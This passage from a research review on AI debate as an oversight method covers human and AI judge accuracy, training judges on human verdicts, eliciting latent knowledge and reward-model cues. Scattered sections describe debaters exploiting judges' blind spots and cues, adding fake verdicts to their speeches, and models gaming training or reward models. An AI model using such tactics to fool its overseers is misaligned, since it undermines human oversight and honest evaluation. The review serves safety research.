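More confident verdicts were more often right. Judges who had read a debate, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, were right 61.3% of the time. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised this to 74%. A cutoff of 85 gave 75% and left just over a quarter of the verdicts. Someone building an imitator could discard low-confidence verdicts, but would probably lose many of the hardest debates with them.

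Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helped people with a related question that the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the final accuracy was 49% to 67%.

The AI judges in the study were off-the-shelf models given a prompt and no training on human verdicts. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models still finished well ahead of people, probably because they had learned many of the facts in training. They had less to gain from a debate, so a small gain, or none, does not by itself mean a model is a poor judge.

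When a model cannot know the answer in advance, people can be more accurate judges than AI models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the hidden-passage setup and found that people were more accurate than AI judges in every format. Those models were much older, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models. Neither experiment shows how accurate a model would be after training on people's verdicts, because it might use less of its own knowledge in order to match them.

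Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the false belief were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. The prompt had told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if they met good reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the result, which looks like stubbornness, may partly reflect how the models dealt with these conflicting instructions.

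### Checking an objection or taking it on trust

A judge can also fail by not checking what a debater points out. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this with programming and logic problems, where the judge could see everything. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it. In the debate condition, the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike in most debate experiments, neither debater had to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

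Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of about 41%. The table shows how macro-F1 changed when the researchers added a critic, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

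| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

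Of the five changes, only the three gains are significant. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Where it didn't help, judges checked less once a critic was present and summarized its objections as if they were testimony.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's account of their own work, gives two examples that show the difference. In one programming problem, the proposed code failed to rule out some impossible inputs. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the code, but with a critic it worked through a small counterexample, found that the critic was right and rejected the code. In another debate, a critic correctly objected that the code gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge drew up a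 table of checks that included a special rule for zero that wasn't in the code, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Besides checking, the pairings differed in how much better the critic was than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The critic was better where debate helped, but had almost no advantage in the other two pairings, so even a judge that checked carefully would have had little to gain. The experiment cannot separate the effects of poor checking and a critic with little advantage, because it had only five pairings and the two problems appeared together. The first gain in the table also depended partly on the prompt, and shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

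Judges in the 2023 study missed clear arguments, which suggests that people can neglect to check too. A dataset of final verdicts records whether a person accepted an objection, but not whether they tested it. A model trained to imitate these verdicts could therefore learn that certain kinds of objection tend to succeed without learning to check whether a particular one is true. Recording people's checks as well would give it more to learn from.

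### Juries and shared errors

A judge's random mistakes do limited harm in training, but predictable ones do more because debaters can learn to exploit them. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots. A judge who is right 90% of the time on ordinary debates could then be wrong on most of those that skilled debaters produce. AISI's agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible sources of such errors.

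Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. If eleven jurors each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if a debater finds an argument that appeals to a bias they all share, so that each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right just 25% of the time, less often than a single juror would be. If all the jurors make exactly the same mistakes, the jury is only as accurate as a single juror.

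The human results in Carro and colleagues fit this pattern. Before the debates, when most individuals were wrong, a majority vote was right in only 43.1% of groups. After the debates, it was right in 62.5%. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers calculated these votes from data they had already collected for other conditions, in which 61.3% of individuals were right after the debate. Most of the improvement came from the debates, and weighted voting added only about four points. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed their verdicts, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

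Weighting by confidence can also fail if people are overconfident when they feel nearly certain. If a debater makes a few jurors sure of the wrong answer, those jurors could outweigh a larger number who are right but doubtful. AISI's agenda suggests giving less weight to people with poor calibration, but measuring calibration requires enough questions with known answers.

Panels of AI judges did worse. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than three, and requiring three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels with different models and personas, outnumbered judges adopted the correct answer more often than they gave it up, although the difference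 was significant only with seven judges.

Several copies of one model trained to imitate human verdicts would make a poor jury because they would all have learned the same errors. Training separate models on different people's verdicts might keep their errors partly independent, but it would not remove a bias that all those people share.

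## Training a judge on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment to the 2023 training plan. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to predict people's verdicts, then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates that GPT-4-Turbo judged. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the accuracy they reached is mainly of historical interest, but the procedure would be much the same with newer models.

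### The transcripts and the labels

The verdicts came from two studies that used the hidden-passage setup, one by Michael and colleagues and the other *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They supplied 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. For each transcript, the model received the question, the two possible answers and the speeches, with tags showing which quotations appeared in the story. It had to output the name of the debater the human judge favored and that judge's confidence, from 50% to 100%, in a form such as "Debater_A | 91%".

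In consultancies, the model was told that the consultant would be defending the wrong answer half the time. It was also told to draw conclusions from what was missing, favoring the other answer if the consultant's case seemed weaker than a case for the true answer would be.

Arnesen and colleagues kept the verdicts as people had given them, so about 10% of the labels favor the wrong answer. Labels for consultancies from the 2024 study also don't quite match their transcripts, because the model was given only the consultant's first speech, while the person whose verdict it had to predict had heard three. The researchers defend this by noting that later verdicts should be more accurate, and that earlier work found judges no more accurate after three rounds than after one. Even so, on these transcripts the model was learning to predict the verdicts of people who had more information than it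 did, which is slightly different from imitating them.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose a person gives debater A a probability q of being right, and the model predicts p. The usual way to score the prediction is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

If the person put 80% on A, the loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.50 when the model also predicts 80%, 0.69 when it predicts 50% and 0.93 when it predicts 99%. The loss is always lowest when the model's prediction matches the person's. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so predicting 80% for A still gives the lowest loss even if B is right. If two debates look the same to the model but one person gave A 95% and another gave A 25%, its best prediction for both is the average, 60%.

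Arnesen and colleagues used a version of this loss for text. Fine-tuning with it trains a model to reproduce its target one piece at a time, so the debater's name and the percentage each contribute to the loss. For the name, q is 1 if the person favored A and 0 if they favored B.

### Reading confidence from a name

The training was meant to fix two faults in GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. Without training, it gave overconfident and poorly calibrated answers when asked for a percentage. It also sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. This bias matters less in a debate, where the judge hears both sides, but it would have made consultancy an unfairly weak comparison. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) reports that the AI judge in an earlier study believed its consultants about 90% of the time.

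After fine-tuning, the judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts of both debates and consultancies. In the team's preliminary experiments, where each side gave a single speech, accuracy rose from 69% to 74%. The average squared error of the judge's probabilities fell from 0.29, which was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, to 0.17. A dishonest debater could raise the untrained judge's error rate by 10 percentage points by restating the question along with its own answer, or by ending its speech with a fake verdict in its own favor. These crude tricks no longer worked on the trained judge, though others that nobody tried might.

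The judge's best-calibrated confidence came from the probabilities it assigned to the debaters' names, rather than the percentage it wrote. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each way the text could continue. If it gives 70% to A's name and 30% to B's, those numbers can serve as its verdict, whatever percentage it writes afterwards. These probabilities clustered near 0% and 100% before fine-tuning, but afterwards they were spread out and matched the judge's accuracy well.

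The loss may explain why. Suppose 100 debates look alike to the model, and people favored A in 70 of them and B in 30, each with 90% stated confidence. The model learns to write "90%" because people wrote that, but it learns to give A's name a probability of 70%, which reflects how often people disagreed.

This readout tracks how often people favor A, not how often A is right. Suppose people pick the wrong side 10% of the time at random. When A has an 80% chance of being right, people will favor A 74% of the time, so a judge that imitates them perfectly will be slightly underconfident. But if nearly everyone falls for the same misleading argument, that judge will be confidently wrong. Good calibration on the held-out transcripts suggests that such shared mistakes were uncommon there, but they could be much more common in debates that people find difficult.

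### From confidence to reward

Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on speeches by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo, then had it debate itself. One debater wrote two alternative speeches at each of its two turns, which produced four versions of the debate. The judge scored all four, and the reward for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's side across the versions that contained it.

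The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. The standard method uses only which response was better. The variant also uses how much better it was. If two speeches led to confidences C₀ and C₁, the model learned to prefer the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₀ − C₁))).

Confidences of 80% and 60% therefore give an 80% preference for the first speech, while 71% and 69% give only 53%. Calibration also mattered for training, because a judge whose confidence was always close to 0% or 100% would have turned small differences between speeches into large differences in reward.

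The researchers used 433 test questions about stories that had not appeared in the training transcripts. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on debates between fully trained debaters than on debates between the same models before self-play. The judge was the same in both cases, and nobody had rewarded the debaters for being right. Training consultants in a similar way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge's verdicts on them more accurate.

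One likely reason is that the trained debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The debaters' win rates under the trained judge and under an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters were not exploiting quirks of the trained judge, though both judges are OpenAI models and could share some weaknesses.

The judge had never seen a transcript from these debaters, so the experiment tests generalization to new speakers, although they were weaker than those in its training data. In the consultancies, the judge generalized poorly at first. Training had stopped it from trusting consultants too much, but it trusted the Llama consultant too little, siding with it only 36% of the time even though the consultant was again right half the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspected that the cause was either Llama's lower skill or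 its difference from the human and GPT-4-Turbo consultants in the training data.

### Easier and harder questions

The researchers also divided the test questions by difficulty. They had the debate model, before self-play, choose which of the two answers to defend. They counted a question as easy if the model chose the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time.

The table shows the judge's accuracy, including on two stronger versions of consultancy. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer. In double consultancy, the judge sees both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

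| Format | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points on both groups, and stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on both. Arnesen and colleagues take this as some evidence that debate could scale to more powerful models, because it helped on harder questions as well as easy ones.

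This measure of difficulty is rough. A question counts as "hard" if a small model got it wrong after reading the story, which is a poor guide to how hard the debate was for a judge who could not see the story. With only two answers to choose from, the model probably got many of the "easy" questions right by luck, so the real gap between easy and hard may be larger than the table shows. The debaters were also versions of the same model, so on a hard question the honest debater had to defend an answer it would not have picked itself. The judge may have done worse on these questions because the honest arguments were worse.

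Even a better measure would not show whether the judge predicts what careful people would conclude, because the researchers scored the judge against the answer key. If careful people were right on 65.7% of the hard debates, as the judge was, the two could still disagree on anywhere from 0% to 69% of them. To find out, someone would have to give people the same debates and plenty of time to judge them.

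The experiment did not test whether a judge trained on easy debates can judge hard ones. The researchers did not limit the training transcripts to easy questions, and even the hard test questions, which came from QuALITY-HARD, had answers that careful readers could find in the story.

### Answering without the debate

A judge can get the right answer without weighing the arguments, either by remembering the story from its original training or by noticing that one answer is worded more like a correct answer than the other. Arnesen and colleagues left some stories out of the judge's fine-tuning data, but this doesn't prevent either shortcut.

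The simplest check is to remove the arguments and see how accurate the judge still is. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 48% of the time, about chance, compared with 76% when they saw a debate. Memory of the stories therefore seems to have helped those judges very little. People without a debate were right 60% of the time. They had presumably not read the stories, so the wording of the answers probably contained clues to the correct one.

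Another experiment found that even without seeing any arguments, a judge could do much better than guessing. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained a judge based on Claude 2 to predict the correct answers to questions about hidden stories. Each debater gave one speech without seeing the other's. Over training, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second, "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without the speeches, stayed at about 67%. The debate helped, and it helped more after training. But the blind judge still beat guessing by about 17 points, compared with about 28 for the trained judge that saw the speeches.

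Removing the arguments shows how well a judge can do without them, but not whether it follows the arguments or its memory when the two conflict. Testing that requires changing the evidence. For example, one could rewrite "The Cool War" so that Pashkov wants the Cubans to make trouble, have two debaters argue over the new version, and see whether the judge changes its verdict. A judge that remembers the published story might stick with its original one. Researchers often swap the order of the debaters, but that only tests whether a judge favors the first or second speaker.

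Research on other model judges suggests that a judge's prior beliefs can affect its verdict even when the instructions rule this out, which may also be a problem for judges trained on human verdicts. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studied models that grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. When the researchers swapped in a different reference, the models often graded by what they already believed. They graded reliably when the new reference matched their beliefs, so they probably had not misunderstood the instructions. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that models asked to rate only how persuasive an argument was gave higher scores to bare assertions they agreed with than to well-made arguments for the opposite view. It found the same bias when models judged debates. Neither study shows what happens after fine-tuning on human verdicts.

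A judge may also use one part of a debate and ignore the rest. Arnesen's judge was as accurate on debates with one speech from each side as on those with two, and only slightly more accurate on debates overall (77%) than on double consultancy (75%), where neither side could reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected its decisions. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to newer judges, although the critic's first objection helped some of them a lot. If a judge trained on human verdicts has learned mainly to compare each side's opening evidence, it may do well on story questions and still fail on a debate where the right verdict depends on whether a reply succeeds.

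### Judges trained on correct answers

George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, trained judges on questions with no hidden text. They took multiple-choice questions in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history, and kept the correct answer and the most plausible wrong one. Copies of GPT-4o debated the two answers for three turns. The debaters had the advantage of general ability rather than access to a story, which is closer to the situation debate is meant for.

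The researchers fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates, using the correct answers as labels rather than human verdicts. They compared it with a blind judge fine-tuned on the same questions and answers without the debates. On 1,000 test questions, GPT-3.5 was right 69.2% of the time when blind and 73.2% with a debate. GPT-4o mini improved from 73.0% to 79.3%. When the debaters chose the best of four possible speeches at each turn, the two judges reached 75.2% and 79.8%. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 did not beat the blind judge with any of the debaters.

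The debates in the training data affected what the judges learned. When the researchers trained them on debates by debaters ranging in skill from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the benefit disappeared. The researchers suggest that the judges had learned to ignore the debates, presumably because weak debaters' arguments were unreliable evidence of the correct answer. Judges trained on human verdicts could learn to do the same if many of the debates in the dataset are badly argued.

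The GPT-3.5 judge was also more accurate on debates between stronger debaters, but a commenter pointed out that it had trained on GPT-4o's debates, so debates between weaker models were also less like its training data. The researchers replied that an untrained judge ranked the debaters in roughly the same order. That supports the idea that some debaters were stronger, but the judge's unfamiliarity with weaker models' debates may still have lowered its accuracy on them.

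George et al. and Arnesen et al. both found that fine-tuning improved a judge, but only Arnesen et al. trained the judge on human verdicts. In preliminary work, they had also tried training on correct answers and found that human verdicts gave better calibration, probably because an answer key contains no degrees of confidence. But training on these verdicts would have done little to discourage a judge from relying on memory, because a judge that remembered every answer and ignored every debate would still have matched about 90% of them.

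## Why success on easy debates leaves the hard ones undecided

A judge's score on easy debates shows how often it gives the expected verdict, but not how it reaches that verdict. Judges that work in different ways can score the same on easy debates but disagree on hard ones, where there are few reliable verdicts to check them against.

### Four rules that fit the same verdicts

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on a human engineer's labels to tell correct code from incorrect code. Even if every label is right, the model could learn either to recognize correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. Both give the same answers in training, but they can differ on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find.

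At least four rules could fit people's verdicts on easy debates. A judge could report the truth as far as it knows it, predict people's careful verdict, predict their quick verdict, or follow a surface cue. Suppose one debater, the critic, says a program has a bug, and the other says it doesn't. On short programs, the critic quotes the faulty line whenever there is a bug, and otherwise has nothing to quote. A judge could then get every verdict right by siding with the critic only when the critic quotes a line. The table shows the verdict each rule would give on four invented programs.

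| Program | Report the truth | Careful verdict | Quick verdict | Surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, obvious bug, critic quotes the line | Bug | Bug | Bug | Bug |
| Short, no bug, critic quotes nothing | No bug | No bug | No bug | No bug |
| Long, bug takes an hour of testing to find, critic quotes nothing | Bug | Bug | No bug | No bug |
| Long, bug that no reader would recognize, critic quotes the line | Bug | No bug | No bug | Bug |

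A thousand more short programs would not distinguish the rules, but the two long programs do, because each rule gives a different pair of answers for them. Following the cue happens to give the right answer on the last program, which careful people get wrong, so a researcher who scored judges on programs like that one could prefer the judge that was following the cue.

### Reporting what a model knows or simulating a person

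In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a similar ambiguity using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after a given series of actions. If a thief is going to leave a convincing fake, the camera will show a diamond, but the system has to predict the theft to predict that image. It therefore contains, in some sense, the information that the diamond will be gone. The problem is how to train another part, the reporter, to give that information when asked.

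The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A "direct translator" reports, in human terms, what the system has worked out about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Both fit the training labels equally well if the labels contain no mistakes, but the human simulator fits better if people made mistakes, because it makes the same ones.

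Friedl and colleagues prove versions of both claims for an idealized model that always does what earns the most reward. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, the model always ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, the model may still end up simulating it, unless the training method favors honesty in some other way. The proof does not show how likely simulation is in this second case.

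Real verdicts, including those that Arnesen and colleagues used, contain mistakes. Mistakes with no pattern should matter less, since a model can't learn to predict them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) likewise predicts that random human errors will average out over training, and focuses on systematic ones, such as those caused by arguments that exploit biases or emotions.

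A judge that imitates careful verdicts is a human simulator by design. That would be a failure in the vault example, but in a debate the debaters are supposed to bring out what they know, and the judge only has to respond to their arguments as a careful person would. A judge that reported the truth instead would depart from its target, though often for the better. It is more worrying if the judge simulates a person in a hurry, or follows a cue without simulating anyone. As in the vault example, the training data can't favor careful verdicts over quick ones if the two are the same on every training debate.

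Even a model that perfectly predicted people's verdicts could miss facts that no one could explain to them. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that AI assistants trained by debate or similar methods can teach people as much as possible before they label the cases. The reporter, the model trained on those labels, could then simulate the best-informed person the assistants could produce and still miss a theft that depends on something they could not explain with a reasonable amount of compute. They compare this to protein folding, where training a model to predict a protein's shape may take much less compute than training one that can also explain it. If debaters have knowledge like this, it can't affect the verdict of a careful person or of a model that predicts what such a person would say.

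These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails. They conclude that training on easy cases cannot guarantee an honest reporter, but they don't claim that it usually produces a dishonest one.

### A judge that sometimes can't check

A good score on easy debates may not show how a judge would decide hard ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge checks the disputed argument whenever it can and otherwise follows a cue. On easy debates it can always check, and it agrees with careful people 95% of the time. An ideal imitator would get the same score, because careful people don't always agree with each other.

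On hard debates, the judge can check only 40% of the time. In the other 60%, the cue matches the careful verdict half the time, which is no better than guessing. The judge's agreement with careful people is therefore

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 50% = 68%.

Now suppose that debaters discover the cue and turn it against the judge, so that it matches the careful verdict only 20% of the time. Agreement falls to

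0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 20% = 50%,

which is what a coin toss would achieve.

The cue has no effect on easy debates, so training on more of them would not remove the judge's reliance on it. That reliance could be left over from early in training, before the judge had learned to check. A test that mixed in a few hard debates might not reveal it either. With 90 easy debates and 10 hard ones, the judge would agree with careful people 92.3% of the time before anyone exploited the cue, and a researcher could easily dismiss the small drop from 95%. This example only shows what is possible. Most measurements of how much real judges rely on cues come from reward models.

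### What learning theory can guarantee

A spam filter trained on one group's email may work badly for a new user whose messages are different. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a rule learned from one kind of data (the source, S) can do on another (the target, T):

ε(T) ≤ ε(S) + ½d + λ

For an imitator, the source is easy debates and the target is hard ones. The imitator makes an error when it favors a different side than a careful person would, so ε(S) is its error rate on easy debates and ε(T) is its error rate on hard ones.

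The divergence, d, depends on all the rules the model could have learned. Any two of these rules disagree with each other on some fraction of easy debates and some fraction of hard ones. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on easy and hard debates that any single rule achieves.

The bound follows from three steps. On hard debates, the imitator's error rate is at most the best rule's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most half the divergence higher on hard debates than on easy ones. On easy debates, it is at most the sum of their error rates.

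In the invented example, ε(S) is 5%. If an ideal imitator would agree with careful people on 95% of hard debates too, and no rule does better, λ is 10%. Even if the judge and the ideal imitator give identical verdicts on all the easy debates, they must disagree on at least 27% of the hard ones, because the judge matches careful people 68% of the time and the imitator 95%. In that case, half the divergence is at least 27%, so the bound is at least 42%, while the judge's actual error rate is 32%. Once debaters exploit the cue, the bound is at least 60%, so it doesn't rule out a judge that does worse than a coin toss.

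For a large neural network, the bound is probably useless. Such a network could learn two rules that agree on every easy debate and disagree on every hard one, for example by treating long transcripts differently from short ones. Half the divergence would then be 100%, so the bound would allow any error rate. Allowing only simple rules would reduce the divergence but could increase λ, because a simple rule may not match careful verdicts on both kinds of debate. Researchers can estimate the divergence from debates that nobody has judged, although a more flexible model requires more of them. They can't measure λ without careful verdicts on hard debates, which they lack. The judge may still succeed on hard debates, but this theorem can't rule out failure.

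A better algorithm would not provide the missing guarantee. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a method with no labels from the target data can fail unless the training and target data are similar and some single rule works well on both. This is true even if the correct way to label each example stays the same, so having careful people judge easy and hard debates by the same standard would not be enough.

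Giving more weight to the training debates that most resemble hard ones does not reliably solve this problem. The same paper shows that this kind of reweighting can greatly improve the result on one problem and badly damage it on another that looks identical in training.

### Reducing a hard question to an easy step

Debate may make hard cases resemble easy ones. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a very long proof in which the debaters end up disagreeing about a single inference in category theory. They agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that a functor has only one left adjoint. Alice denies that the free functor must therefore be unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that Alice is wrong, because the inference has the same form as an everyday one: if a town has one mayor, and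 a mayor has one deputy, the town has one deputy mayor. An imitator that had learned to check everyday arguments of this form might be able to check this one too.

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two debaters argue about a large, complicated change to a program and narrow their dispute to which version of a library the live system uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

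This also supports Barnes's suggestion on AXRP of imitating people's judgments of small parts of a transcript. People can judge those parts directly, so there is no distributional shift for the model, although it would need new human judgments as the debates changed. An imitator trained on short steps from hard debates might therefore be more reliable than one trained on whole transcripts of easy debates.

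This works only if the argument has a decisive step and the debaters can find it. They can't find it when the argument is obfuscated, and some conclusions have no decisive step because they depend on many pieces of weak evidence. For those cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, which works if the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition. Irving and colleagues are not sure that it works in general.

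The step must also mean the same thing on its own as it did in the full argument. In one of the physics debates Barnes described, about melting icebergs, a debater sometimes used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice and sometimes to mean the ice plus an air bubble inside it. Someone who judged each part separately could accept both without noticing the switch. Barnes favored asking a copy of the debater, saved from the moment it made the statement, what it had meant. Because the copy predates the later arguments, it can't pick the meaning that suits them. If the judge reads the whole transcript instead, it must again deal with unfamiliar terms and long arguments, and may fall back on a cue.

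Finally, small errors about individual steps must not change the overall answer. In the debate rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, one debater breaks a problem into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The method needs stability, meaning that slightly different estimates would lead to the same conclusion. Suppose people will approve a plan if its chance of success is above 50%. A small error could reverse their decision if the estimate is 50.2%, but not if it is 80%.

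*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) equates stability with a limit on "fractional block sensitivity", roughly the number of separate groups of claims that could each overturn the conclusion. If a question is unstable, the rules Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose give no answer, which is safe but not useful. Stability also protects only against small errors, but a judge that falls back on a misleading cue can make large ones.

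### Whether pretraining favors the right rule

The other optimistic reply is that a judge built on a language model has already learned a great deal about arguments before it is trained on any verdicts. In the 2021 post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that many optimistic machine learning researchers expect sufficiently capable models to learn to answer honestly instead of gaming their training. They hope honesty is the natural thing for a model to learn.

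In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest why a model might learn to judge correctly even when some of its training labels are wrong. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first. If a model already has a good idea of what makes an answer right, using that idea may be simpler than learning a teacher's scattered mistakes. Some experiments in which strong models learn from weaker ones support this. But Harris and colleagues also expect models to learn systematic mistakes when a simple habit, such as agreeing with the user, explains many of the labels.

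For a debate judge, the reply has to assume that weighing arguments carefully is the easiest rule for the model to learn from the verdicts. A rule based on a cue such as length is simpler and could predict most of the verdicts on easy debates. A language model may also easily learn to predict quick verdicts, since people presumably wrote much of its training text without thinking for long. Favoring models that do less computation might not help either. Christiano and colleagues considered this for the vault, hoping that looking up an answer would take less computation than simulating a person. In a debate judge, it could favor quick verdicts or reliance on a cue, because careful judgment takes more computation.

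Barnes was skeptical that neural networks favor the right rules by default. In her example, every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow, so a network could learn to recognize huskies by the snow. People who know what a dog is would reject that rule, even if they had never heard of huskies. She described a method called imitative generalization, which searches for written instructions that fit the data and seem sensible to people. People could then reject a rule such as "side with the longer speech" before any model used it. Researchers have not yet solved how to write down everything a neural network can learn in a form that people can understand.

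Recent evidence also gives little reason to rely on pretraining alone. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested models on data where some other feature stood out more than the truth. No method they tried, including training on easier problems, was reliably accurate.

Researchers could tell a model which kind of verdict to predict instead of leaving it to infer this. Harris and colleagues label each training example with a description of the evaluator, then ask the model to answer for a better evaluator than any it has seen. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied, and the label showed how easily the evaluator could be swayed. At test time, the label described an evaluator who could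 not be swayed. The model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

That average combines very different results. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, while in the other three it kept the original model's tendency to agree with the user. The runs differed only in their random seed, so even with helpful labels, chance affected which rule the model learned. Researchers could similarly record in a debate dataset how much time and help each person had, then ask the judge for a more careful verdict than any it had seen. But the judge would have to predict what more care would change, which is much harder for a difficult debate than for a one-digit sum.

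## Surface cues of human approval in reward models

Of the systems researchers have studied in depth, reward models are the most similar to debate judges. Developers train both on people's choices, then apply them to outputs those people never saw, often written by a model that is learning to score well. But a reward model usually scores answers that no opponent has challenged, so evidence about reward models applies only partly to debate judges.

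### How a cue earns weight

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard formula for people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(R₁ preferred to R₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers the first response, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training minimizes the average of −log P over the choices people made, which raises the scores of responses with features that tend to appear in preferred ones.

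Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, a widely used training set. When only one of the two responses contained a list, people chose that response 65.5% of the time. If a reward model used no other feature of these pairs, it would best fit people's choices by adding w points for a list, where σ(w) = 0.655, so w = ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. People chose the response with jargon in 54.4% of such comparisons, which corresponds to about 0.18 points.

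This can happen even if people don't care about lists. If better answers tend to contain lists, a list predicts the choices of people who never notice the formatting. A model that measures quality poorly can therefore use lists to improve its predictions, though it wouldn't need them if it measured quality perfectly. Lists also matter more on harder questions, because when a model can't tell which answer is right, the answers' content adds almost nothing to the difference in score, while a list still adds 0.64.

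*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model scoring explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence explanation scored 4.48. Wrongly changing "superposition" to "entanglement" lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

### Reward models and internet personas

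In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how reward models behave on data unlike their training data. They built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. Each shift pairs a training set with a different test set. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, which is now very old.

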